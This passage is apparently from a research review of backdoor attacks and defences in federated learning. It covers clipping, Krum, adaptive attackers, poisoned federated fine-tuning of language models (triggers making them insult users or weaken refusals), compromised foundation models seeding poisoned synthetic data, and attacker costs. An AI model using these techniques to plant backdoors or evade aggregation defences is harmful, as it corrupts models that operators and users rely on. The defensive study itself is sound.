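A server could discard every update whose norm, or overall size, exceeds a limit $M$. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows $M$ exactly and ask what the attacker can still do. They observe that discarding is then equivalent to clipping, because an attacker who knows the limit will never exceed it.

Their attacker uses model replacement, and the update must stay within $M$ even after the attacker has multiplied it by the scaling factor, $\beta$. The attacker therefore has to find a backdoored model $w^*$ whose distance from the global model $w_t$ satisfies

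$$\|w^* - w_t\| \le \frac{M}{\beta}$$

With 30 clients of similar size in the round and a server learning rate of 1, $\beta$ is about 30. A limit of 3 therefore keeps the attacker within 0.1 of the global model, a limit of 5 within 0.17 and a limit of 10 within 0.33.

The test used handwritten digits from EMNIST, with one attacker in every round. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Accuracy held up because clipping rarely affected honest updates, 90% of which had norms below 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but adding a small amount of random noise to the clipped updates then weakened the attack without much harm to accuracy. A server that runs secure aggregation has no access to the sizes of individual updates, which makes the limit harder to choose, and the team offers no method for choosing either the limit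 or the noise.

Clipping at 3 worked even though the attacker knew the limit, because it restricts what any client can do to the model, whatever the attacker knows. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the best one within the limit. An attacker might directly design the most damaging update the limit allows, or plan over several rounds.

Clipping did worse in later tests, and in earlier ones on text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested it together with noise on next-word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round and a limit that the attacker knew. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients. For five of the ten trigger sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the clipping limit of 15 used in part of the test. Limits low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's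 accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues reached a 90% success rate against clipping on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 20, by scaling its update to exactly the limit. They argue that a limit tight enough to prevent this would ruin the model. The digit test favoured the defence in at least one respect, because honest clients held some of the targeted 7s with correct labels.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and a geometric median

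Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues compared two attackers using their edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs. The data poisoner changed only the data, while the model poisoner also controlled local training and kept the poisoned model close to the global one. The attacker took part in every tenth round. The defences were clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a small amount of noise, and RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

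| Defence | Data poisoning, CIFAR-10 photographs | Data poisoning, tweets | Constrained model poisoning, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Got through | Got through | Got through |
| RFA (geometric median) | Got through | Got through | Got through |
| Multi-Krum | Blocked | Got through | Got through |
| Krum | Blocked | Blocked | Got through |

The constrained model poisoner also got past the noise. The team attributes the pattern to the size of the updates. Nothing limits how far a data poisoner's model moves during training, so its update tends to be large and far from the others, and Krum and Multi-Krum reject it. Clipping and the geometric median let in part of every update, so the attacker can build up the backdoor gradually. On tweets, the poisoned update was apparently close enough to the others for Multi-Krum, which accepts several updates, but too far for Krum, which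 accepts one.

An attacker who controls local training can keep its model close to the global model, and the right distance is much easier to choose if the attacker knows how strict the server is. Wang and colleagues describe their constraints as carefully tuned. To tune them as well outside an experiment, an attacker would need to know the defence's settings or see whether earlier attempts had worked. The results also depend on how strong the defender makes each defence. In a separate test, the team found that adding noise could stop the backdoor but lowered accuracy.

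Krum can help an attacker who knows the server uses it. Near the end of training, it tends to select models close to the current global model, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues had every compromised client submit a backdoored model close to the global one. In a round of 1,000 clients, a tiny fraction of malicious ones made Krum very likely to choose the backdoored model. Krum does not average models, so the chosen model becomes the next global model and the attacker does not need to scale it. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues did not test the scaled version of their attack against Krum.

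### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

A rule that rejects unusual-looking updates will also reject updates from honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave photographs of Southwest planes to the attacker and ten honest clients, and Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several honest clients with such photographs took part in the same round.

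The team then measured how this affects the finished model. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all taking part in every round, and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. They measured fairness as the accuracy of the worst-served client divided by that of the best-served one, so 1 means equal treatment. Krum blocked the backdoor but also excluded the client with the WOW photographs, so the global model did badly on those planes and the fairness ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio improved but the backdoor succeeded.

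Similarly, as the team increased the noise, accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or on the test set as a whole. A defence strict enough to stop an attacker who imitates honest clients will probably reduce accuracy most for people with unusual handwriting, dialects or medical conditions.

### How often researchers test an aware attacker

Most claims that a defence works come from the team that built it, and many of those teams test it only against attackers who make no attempt to get round it. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning and found six common weaknesses in how researchers test them:

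| Weakness in testing | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Simple datasets, on which even weak defences look strong | About 30% of papers relied on MNIST digits |
| Data spread evenly across clients | About 50% |
| A slow training algorithm, which gives attackers more time | About 40% |
| Only small federations | Only 24% tested the cross-device setting |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs | About 40% |
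| One overall accuracy figure for everyone | Only 4% also measured results for individual clients |

They recommend testing each defence against the strongest published attacks and against one designed to beat it. They did this for FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that stray too far from the prediction. A malicious client that knows the method can make the same prediction and stay near it. Against this attack, FLDetector missed malicious clients in all but one of the combinations of dataset, algorithm and attacker share they tried, and it also removed honest clients.

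On the FEMNIST handwriting data, FLDetector missed every malicious client. That failure is little evidence about the effect of the attacker's awareness, because FLDetector also missed them all in another test on the same data, where Khan and colleagues made only small changes to the features or labels. Their results are good evidence that a filter can fail once the attacker knows about it, but their attacks were untargeted, so the results don't measure how well a backdoor would then work.

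*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, gives a more favourable count. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences, most of them outside federated learning. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The review's introduction nevertheless says that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. The count is more reliable than that statement, though a paper may consider an adaptive attacker and still choose a weak one. The five most common attacks in the reviewed papers are also old, and the newest dates from 2021.

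### What recent defences withstand

By 2025, when the two reviews end, Fenaux and colleagues had set out to build the hardest test of defences they could. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round, and can coordinate all the malicious clients. They designed attacks on 13 existing defences and tested seven of those defences. All seven failed with between one and four malicious clients out of 20.

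Their explanation turns on a quantity $\delta$, the average distance between malicious and honest updates. Filters and limits on influence work against attacks with a large $\delta$, above some value $\delta_1$. Removal defences work against attacks with a small $\delta$, below some value $\delta_2$. One removal defence, which the team adapted for federated learning, has the server retrain the combined model briefly on a small clean dataset. An attacker facing both kinds can succeed only if

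$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

If the two defences overlap, so that $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$, no such $\delta$ exists. The team tested this by adding retraining on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, to each filter or limit. The table gives the number of malicious clients, out of 20, that the attacker needed on CIFAR-10. Where eight were not enough, the rates shown are for eight malicious clients.

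| Defence | Needed without retraining | Needed with retraining | Success rate with retraining | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics, which scores updates on three measures of distance | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median of means, which compares averages of random groups | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |

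The team calls the first three combinations undefeated, but only by treating success rates below 50% as safe. With Multi-Metrics, the model still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of triggered photographs. Most ordinary attacks succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time against the same combinations, so the higher rates are largely due to the team's tailored attacks. The model also lost between five and ten points of ordinary accuracy compared with an undefended one. The team claims that the test covers the worst case, but it designed the attacks for the filters alone. It argues that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination, but it doesn't prove that its attacks are optimal against the filters.

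*FedSurrogate* (2026) tests its defence against three attacks, with an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and controls 20% of clients. One attack poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The team that built the defence designed the other two to imitate the direction of an honest update layer by layer. Attack success rates stayed below 2.6% on both datasets. The defence lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points compared with an undefended server, depending on the number of clients. Full knowledge is a weaker assumption here than in *Hammer and Anvil*, because the attacker does not see the real honest updates and instead imitates one made from the malicious client's own clean data.

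*When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of defences for systems that detect network intrusions, also uses an attacker who knows the defence. The paper lists as a limitation that this attacker is weaker than those in recent work. The defences it tests require the server to have a clean dataset that does not overlap with the clients' data and to know an upper bound on the number of malicious clients.

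Even defences that do well against a few malicious clients can fail against an attacker who knows nothing about them. In the instruction-tuning study, FreqFed, like Krum, held up only while clean clients were in the majority. With FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates to the real ones before combining them, the attack's success rate rose gradually even while clean clients were in the majority. When many clients each hold a few poisoned examples, each update looks normal and the filters cannot single any out, so an attacker who can get poisoned text into that many clients' data does not need to know which filter the server runs. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* concludes that defences should stop assuming that honest clients send completely clean updates.

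### Should a defence have to withstand an attacker who knows it?

Fenaux and colleagues argue, by analogy with cryptography, for assuming a worst-case attacker. If a defence holds against an attacker who knows nearly everything, it will hold against anyone who knows less, so nobody has to guess what real attackers know. In their view, most earlier work instead estimates safety against an average attacker.

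Keeping the defence secret offers weak protection. Many people handle the server code, some federations use open-source software, and the server sends some settings to every client. An attacker can also probe a secret defence, and secure aggregation makes probing safer by hiding who sent a failed attempt. An operator can easily replace a leaked encryption key but may have to redesign a leaked aggregation rule. The operator might not notice that the rule had stopped working, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses before attackers do. Multi-Metrics, for example, weights the updates it selects by the amount of data each client reports having. Fenaux and colleagues noticed from the published method that a client could take over the model by lying about this amount.

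The simplest objection to the worst-case standard is that defences which cope with hard attacks do not always cope with easy ones. Abad and colleagues found this, and report one defence that let the basic pixel-pattern attack succeed 93.8% of the time. Without a proof, a defence that passes a worst-case test in an experiment still needs testing against simple attacks. A proof may be a long way off. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any model that can be fooled by small changes to its inputs can also be backdoored by a small change to its weights. They conclude that guaranteeing the absence of backdoors is at least as hard as solving the older problem of models being fooled by small input changes.

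The strictest tests also assume advantages that a real attacker would rarely have. Under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates even from the server, an attacker cannot see every honest update before sending its own. Defences built for an attacker who can see them still reduce accuracy for honest users, whether or not such an attacker exists. The number of malicious clients matters as much as what they know. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts, with more than 300,000 users as clients. An attack designed with knowledge of the aggregation rule did serious damage with 20% of clients, which would mean taking over at least 60,000 devices. With under 2%, it had no effect even on plain averaging. That attack was untargeted, so a backdoor might need fewer clients.

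These objections apply mostly to assumptions about the honest updates and the number of clients. They are much weaker against the assumption that the attacker knows the rule and its settings, which the attacker may learn just by reading a published paper or the program on a phone. A defence that fails once the attacker has that information is hard to recommend. Tests that also reveal the honest updates to the attacker are useful for finding a defence's limits, provided that researchers report them separately.

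The comparison with cryptography is also incomplete, because Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender one secret, the key, and most aggregation rules have no equivalent. In defences that use retraining, the server's clean dataset could serve as the key. Sun and colleagues mention, but did not test, having the server choose the norm limit at random, so that the method would be public and only the current limit secret.

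## How the requirements change in other kinds of federation

The attackers described so far all join federations in which one server combines updates to one model and every client holds labelled examples for the same task. Some federations divide the data differently, have no server, or rely on a model that somebody else trained, and this changes what an attacker needs.

| Federation | What the attacker needs that ordinary averaging does not require | What the attacker gains |
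|---|---|---|
| Vertical: parties hold different features of the same people | Labels for some of those people, and usually knowledge of the task | Control over part of the input to every prediction |
| Decentralised: clients exchange models directly | Nothing at the start, but the unseen network of links affects the result | Neighbours' individual updates and a copy of the defence |
| Fine-tuning of a language model | For an outsider, knowledge of where clients collect their text | Often a public base model to practise on |
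| Server trains on synthetic data from an outside model | Access to the server's prompts or to the outside model | A backdoor in the model every client starts from |

### Vertical federations

Suppose an insurer wants to predict how risky an applicant is. It knows how past applicants turned out, while a maker of fitness watches and a health centre hold other records on the same people. In vertical federated learning, such parties train one model in pieces. The watch maker and the health centre each run their own piece on their own records and send the insurer the output, a list of numbers called an embedding. The insurer feeds the embeddings into a final classifier, compares the prediction with the true outcome, and tells each party how to adjust its piece. The parties repeat the exchange of embeddings for every later prediction. WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses vertical federated learning to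 assess loans to small businesses, as Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *Is the Trigger Essential?*

A malicious watch maker always supplies part of the classifier's input, so it can easily add a trigger when the model is in use. Planting the backdoor during training is harder, because only the insurer has the outcomes. The keyboard attacker writes both the trigger sentence and its continuation, but the watch maker cannot relabel a high-risk applicant as low-risk. It must instead add its trigger to the data of people the insurer already counts as low-risk, so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with low risk. This requires knowing who some of those people are.

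*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine published attacks and finds that all of them depend on knowledge of this sort. Some need a single labelled example of the target class, others need labelled examples of every class, and some need the classifier's output scores. The insurer does not have to reveal any of this. The paper therefore defines a practical attacker as one who can send any embedding but knows nothing about the task in advance, not even the number of classes, and concludes that no existing attack is feasible for this attacker.

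The team does not offer a new attack in their place. It outlines the steps that a feasible one would have to follow:

1. Group the training examples that seem to belong to the same class, without knowing what the classes are.
2. Give each group a made-up label and its own trigger, and plant all the triggers at once.
3. After deployment, send queries with each trigger and observe the responses to work out which class it produces.

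The third step still requires some view of the outcome. The watch maker receives no predictions, so it might have to submit test applications and see which ones the insurer accepts. The second step also looks difficult. When researchers planted triggers for all classes together on a satellite-image task, one of the strongest attacks succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others.

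The team then gave the nine attacks the knowledge they assume and ran them all in the same setting. Its success measure averages over all classes, including the target, so a trigger that does nothing scores about one divided by the number of classes. The table compares that floor with the nine attacks:

| Dataset | Classes | Score of a useless trigger | Median attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
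| CIFAR-10, split artificially | 10 | 10% | 57% | 92% |
| Satellite | 4 | 25% | 28% | 100% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 6% | 8% | 72% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20% | 33% | 99% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33% | 90% | 96% |
| NUSWIDE | 2 | 50% | 94% | 100% |

Most attacks worked well on Vehicle and NUSWIDE, but on Satellite and KUHAR the typical attack did little better than a useless trigger, even with the knowledge it was assumed to have. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack was consistently strong. That seems slightly harsh, because BackSplitVFL had a success rate of at least 72% on all six datasets. However, it lowered ordinary performance on Satellite by more than nine points, and its embeddings were easy to tell from honest ones. The other attacks that worked were also easy to detect.

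Good labels helped the attacker only in some cases. For LFBA, an attack that infers most of its labels, a 20% reduction in label quality could lower the success rate by more than 25% on the datasets where the attack worked. On the Satellite dataset, it failed even with the true labels.

Researchers disagree about whether a party could obtain the necessary labels. Liu and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a party has a few, because the parties agree on a training objective and typically share a small number of examples before they begin. An attacker might also buy labelled data or find it in public sources. Zhao and colleagues answer that the party with the labels need not share anything. Assuming that an attacker knows nothing seems too strict for many partnerships, since a watch maker that signs a contract with an insurer could probably guess the task, though this would not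 reveal which customers turned out to be high-risk.

Liu and colleagues also show an attack that doesn't tamper with training. The attacker trains honestly and records its own embeddings, which tend to cluster by class. It uses a few labelled examples to match clusters to classes. When the model is in use, the attacker replaces a person's embedding with an amplified one typical of the class it wants the model to predict. The attack still performed well with 32 parties supplying features and only one set of labelled examples. Because it plants nothing in the model, it is closer to a forged input than to a backdoor, and checks on training can't detect it.

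### Federations without a server

In decentralised federated learning, clients pass models directly to one another, as connected vehicles might. Each client has its own version of the model and a fixed set of neighbours. In *BackDFL*, client $i$ first trains its model locally, which gives $w'_{i,t}$, and then mixes it with the models its neighbours send:

$$w_{i,t+1} = \alpha\, w'_{i,t} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{AGG}\big(\{w'_{j,t} : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\big)$$

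AGG is the aggregation rule, which each client now runs for itself. $\alpha$ sets how much a client relies on its own training, and most of the tests set it to 0.5.

The attacker knows the compromised clients' data, their aggregation rule and its settings. It also sees the individual models that neighbours send, which secure aggregation would hide in a federation with a server. It does not know how the rest of the network is connected. On the weak-to-strong grid, this attacker is strong on the local process and close to strong on the defence, because honest clients usually run the same rule as the compromised ones, so the attacker learns it without extra effort.

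By default, the federation has 20 clients with ten neighbours each. The attacker controls three of the clients (15%), and each of those poisons a quarter of its data. The benchmark first compares federations with and without a server on a task that recognises people's activities from smartphone sensors. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a defence called SPP held the attack success rate to between 16% and 21%. Without one, SPP let it rise to nearly 100%, and the other two also did worse. According to *BackDFL*, the defences weaken because a client that sees only a few neighbours has too few updates to recognise an unusual one, and because its own model, which it uses for comparison, gradually absorbs the backdoor.

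The next tests ran three attacks against 13 defences on photographs and traffic signs. The success rates are averages over the defences and both datasets, and a failure is a rate of at least 50%:

| Attack | Data spread evenly | Data spread unevenly | Share of tests in which the defence failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| A3FL | 33% | 52% | 35% |
| IBA | 57% | 74% | 75% |

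Each underlying figure comes from the worst-affected honest client, so the averages overstate how far the backdoor spread through the whole network. On photographs, IBA succeeded at least 68% of the time against every defence. But Dao and colleagues found that its trigger often works on those photographs without any poisoning, so much of that success may not depend on the federation. The traffic-sign results are more informative. Six defences held IBA to 10% or less when the data was evenly spread, but only three kept it below 50% when the data was unevenly spread.

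The network's structure affected the attack's success even though the attacker didn't know it. With no defence on the activity task, the peak success rate was 65% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each, and 98% in a ring, where each client has only two. Only two of the 13 defences removed the backdoor on all six network shapes, and that was on the easiest task with the weakest of the three attacks. *BackDFL* does not test an attacker who knows the network and chooses which clients to compromise, but the large differences between shapes suggest that this knowledge could help.

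*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) is more favourable to decentralised training. When a vehicle trained alone to detect threats, poisoning less than 10% of its data gave a backdoor a 90% success rate, and learning from other vehicles made the model more resilient. This is compatible with the benchmark's result, because the vehicle study compares decentralised training with no collaboration, while the benchmark compares it with a central server. Honest models from neighbours weaken a backdoor, but less reliably than a server that receives everyone's updates.

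### Fine-tuning a language model together

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together usually start from an existing one, such as a Llama model. They train and exchange only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. If the base model is public, an outsider can download it and test poisoned text on it before any contact with the federation. The outsider then has the architecture and starting parameters, which outsiders to an ordinary federation usually lack.

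*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five data-poisoning attacks, three of them designed for language models, work when language models are trained federatedly. The tests used three models of about seven billion parameters and ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Up to four clients were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. One goal was to make the model insult the user whenever a prompt contained a trigger such as "Discussing OpenAI". With four malicious clients and plain averaging, the attacks on Llama succeeded 44% to 92% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 3% of the time without it. On Mistral, the same attacks succeeded only 7% to 38% of the time.

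The number of malicious clients made a large difference. The first three rows come from a separate test of that number, and the last from the main test on Llama:

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Average success rate over the five attacks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% and 37% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% and 36% |
| 3 | 38% | 4% and 73% |
| 4 | 68% | 44% and 92% |

Data poisoning therefore still works in this setting, but unreliably, and it needed a large share of the clients. One attack succeeded 36% of the time with two malicious clients and 4% with three. The malicious clients also multiplied their updates by 1.2. A client that only poisons its data cannot do this, so data poisoning alone might have done slightly worse.

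More control over the update did not solve the attacker's problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the multiplier to 2, the model collapsed and kept repeating "2024". Model replacement, the strongest technique in ordinary federations, would need a multiplier of about ten in a federation of ten, so it may be unusable here, at least in its simple form.

Two of the paper's other results weaken the case that these were working backdoors. In the jailbreak test, where the aim was to make the model answer harmful requests, Llama complied 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The poisoned text had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general, which an ordinary safety test could reveal. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 353 with the paper's own defence but above 255,000 after plain averaging, which suggests that the undefended model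 was badly damaged.

The defence assumes that malicious clients' updates resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do, because the attackers share a goal. It identified about 95% of malicious updates with four malicious clients, but only 30% to 40% with one. It also assumes that most clients are honest.

An attacker may not need to control a client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* studies an outsider who plants poisoned text on public platforms or in crowd-sourced datasets, where honest organisations collect it. With 2% of every client's data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time, and at 6% or more the rate levelled off near 95%. Even an ordinary word such as "Firstly" worked as a trigger. Concentrating the poison in a few clients was much less effective. With the poisoning rate fixed at 10%,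 the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one client in ten held poisoned text and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did.

This outsider only needs to know which sources the organisations collect from and have a way to get text into enough of them. They need no access to the model or the training. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a similar attacker, a user of the clients' own applications whose messages end up in the training data, and reports that existing defences are vulnerable to it. On the weak-to-strong grid, both attackers are weaker than the weak attacker, who controls some clients. The experiments had only ten clients, and the researchers chose how much poison each received. A real outsider would have to plant enough text without knowing how much of it the organisations would collect or filter out.

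### Poisoning the server's synthetic data

Some federated learning servers need training examples, but the real ones stay on the clients. So a server can use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4, to generate synthetic examples. The server trains an initial model on them, sends that model to the clients, and later uses the same examples to combine what the clients have learned. An attacker who corrupts the synthetic examples can plant a backdoor without compromising any client.

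*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes an early version, in which the server downloads an open-source language model that an attacker has already compromised with hidden instructions. These instructions name the trigger and target class and give a few examples. When the server uses the model to generate training data, some of that data contains the trigger and has the wrong label. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) extends the attack to clients that run different kinds of models and learn from one another's predictions on the synthetic data.

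In the threat model of *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024), the attacker has no access to any client's data or training but can insert instructions into the server's queries to the foundation model. The attacker must know the task well enough to name a target class and must have access to those queries. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), which tested the attack, calls it external, but someone who can edit the server's prompts already has access to part of the server's software. The 2023 version is easier to imagine as an attack from outside, because the operator unknowingly brings in the compromised model.

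The backdoor lasts because the server keeps teaching it. In each round, the server adjusts the combined model $\mathcal{G}$ to minimise the following loss, averaged over the synthetic examples:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\mathcal{G}(x), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 D_{KL}\big(\sigma(\mathcal{G}(x)/\tau),\ \sigma(\bar g_t(x)/\tau)\big)$$

The first term is the error on the synthetic labels $y$, some of which the attacker chose, so the server directly trains on the poison again. The second term measures the difference between the model's predictions and the clients' average predictions, $\bar g_t(x)$. The function $\sigma$ turns outputs into probabilities, $\tau$ softens them, and $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the mixing weight above, balances the two terms. Every client started from the backdoored model, so their average prediction for a triggered example also favours the attacker's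 class. Clean training on the clients weakens the backdoor between these steps, but the server then restores it.

Li and colleagues compared this with a conventional attack by compromised clients, using 10,000 synthetic examples for each dataset. The larger federations had 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100, and the smaller ones had ten and five:

| Dataset and how it is spread | Larger federation: client attack / synthetic-data attack | Smaller federation: client attack / synthetic-data attack |
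|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly | 4% / 96% | 41% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, unevenly | 8% / 94% | 29% / 92% |
| CIFAR-100, evenly | 7% / 90% | 64% / 87% |

The gap depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the client attack. When Bi and Li tuned a pixel-pattern attack to be potent, two compromised clients in a federation of ten achieved a 96.5% success rate on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data. Poisoned synthetic data still has an advantage in larger federations because it reaches every client through the starting model, whereas a client attacker must compromise more clients as the federation grows.

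Filters that look for unusual clients have little to detect, because every client is honest and trains from the same infected model. Bi and Li tested seven existing defences. In the federation of ten with evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with no defence and 93.4% with Krum. Limiting the size of updates only reduced the rate to 72.4%.

They proposed a defence that limits how strongly the model's internal units can respond, reasoning that triggers tend to produce abnormally large responses. The server sets the limits using its own synthetic examples, poisoned or not, and withholds them from clients until training ends so that attackers cannot adapt to them. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 2% and 23%, usually lowering accuracy by less than five points. The defence was less effective against compromised clients, whose attacks still succeeded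 22% to 41% of the time. All the tests used standard triggers, and none used an attack designed to stay under the limits, so they provide little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

In a later paper, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server reconstructs examples resembling the clients' data from the updates they send, then uses them to plant advertisements in the answers of a question-answering model. This attacker must run the server and see the clients' updates, but needs neither clients' data nor influence over a foundation model's prompts. The backdoor gradually faded when clients continued training the finished model on their own clean data. The synthetic-data attack survived clients' clean training because the server trained the backdoor into the model again every round, which stops once a client keeps its own copy of the model.

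## What the attack costs compared with data poisoning

An attacker who controls a client's training can sometimes do with one client what would take a data poisoner 20 or more. Whether that makes the attack cheaper depends on what each client costs. Researchers have published many success rates but few prices, and those prices are rough estimates, mostly from work on untargeted attacks.

### What the attacker pays for

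A simple formula adds up the parts of the cost:

$$C = n\,(c + uT) + K + pL$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients the attacker compromises and $c$ is the price of compromising one. Keeping a client compromised costs $u$ per day for $T$ days. $K$ is the cost shared across all the clients, mainly for coordinating them and writing the attack software. The last term is the expected loss from detection, which is the probability $p$ that someone notices the attack multiplied by the attacker's loss $L$ if that happens.

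An attacker who pays people to type sentences about pasta from Astoria into their phones has a small $c$, hardly any upkeep and no software to write. Replacing the keyboard's training program costs more on all three counts, but the attacker hopes to offset this by needing a smaller $n$.

An attacker who controls a phone loses little if detected. In a large cross-device federation a phone will probably take part once at most, so a ban after a bad update takes away almost nothing, and under secure aggregation the server cannot tell which phone to ban. However, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms, five of which lack secure aggregation, so a greatly enlarged update would be visible on those five. In a cross-silo federation, $L$ is much larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a bank that sabotages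 a shared model breaches its contract, and that an outsider who hacks the bank risks prosecution.

### Does more control always cost more?

Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, a survey, rank five kinds of attack:

| Attack | Cost | Success rate | How long the backdoor lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping: wrong labels on chosen examples | Low | Low | Short |
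| Centralised trigger: one attacker plants the whole trigger | Low | Low | Short |
| Coordinated trigger: several attackers each plant a piece | Medium | High | Medium |
| Local model replacement: the attacker controls local training | High | High | Long |
| Attack on aggregation | Highest | Highest | Long |

The ranks are qualitative and not based on prices. The bottom row also mixes two different attacks. In one passage of the survey, the attacker controls the server's algorithm for combining updates. In another, the attacker only enlarges the update from a compromised client. The first attack needs no compromised clients, so it belongs in a different comparison. The second only requires multiplying the update, which takes almost no effort once the attacker controls the client's software. The attacker still needs information about the federation, so for a malicious client the last step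 up the ranking is mostly an increase in what the attacker must know.

The remaining ranks are plausible as estimates of the effort needed per client, since taking over a phone's software is harder than feeding it bad text. They are less reliable as estimates of the effort needed per successful backdoor. According to the survey, averaging often dilutes the effect of a single label-flipping client, so the attacker needs several clients that the server picks in several rounds. Poisoning the data of enough clients can take more effort than fully controlling a few.

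### The price of a phone and the number within reach

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to assemble the clients for model poisoning. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which removes the operating system's restrictions on changing software. The attacker can also rent an existing botnet, a network of hijacked devices, if it is undetected and gives administrator access, or build a new one by compromising a popular app or a software component that many apps share.

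The attacker also has to maintain the malware and keep it hidden from antivirus software and from checks such as Android's SafetyNet. This may require skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app and to work out each new training task, since these change often. The same engineers could use their access to the infected devices to steal passwords, commit advertising fraud or demand ransoms. An attacker who wants money would therefore compare the backdoor with those crimes as well as with data poisoning.

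The team uses earlier surveys and discussion among specialists to derive practical upper limits on the fraction of clients an attacker can compromise, of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Most earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, 25% of clients would be 250 million phones.

These ceilings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them. They assume the operator already blocks fake accounts, and the team chose them for a study of untargeted attacks. They probably apply to backdoors too, because the number of phones an attacker can take over depends little on what the attacker does with them. The budget might differ, because a backdoor that reliably promotes one product could be worth more to the attacker than making a keyboard slightly worse.

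The paper's damage figures are harder to apply to backdoors, and they conflict with one another. According to its introduction, data poisoning at its ceiling lowered accuracy on FEMNIST handwriting from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning at its ceiling lowered it to 73.4%. The results section gives a loss of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning. These figures are for plain averaging. With clipping or another robust rule, either attack lowered accuracy by at most one point. So even for untargeted attacks, the paper's results don't show which attacker does more damage at the ceiling.

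### A federation of a billion phones

Suppose a federation has a billion phones and the server picks 1,000 of them at random for each round. The ceilings then give the following, using the formula $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$ for the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client:

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Compromised phones | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
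| Hardware cost at $25 a phone | No published price | $2.5 million |
| Average number in a round | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one in a round | 63% | 9.5% |

The $2.5 million covers only the phones, without rooting, upkeep or engineers. Most of those phones would never take part. Over 1,000 rounds the server makes a million picks, so about 100 of the attacker's phones would get a turn, and each malicious update would have cost $25,000 in hardware. With $N$ phones in the federation, $m$ picks per round and $r$ rounds, the hardware cost per malicious update is

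$$\frac{cN}{mr}$$

In this formula, the price per malicious update doesn't depend on how many phones the attacker buys, because twice as many phones produce twice as many malicious updates. The price is much lower in a smaller federation, falling to $250 with ten million phones instead of a billion.

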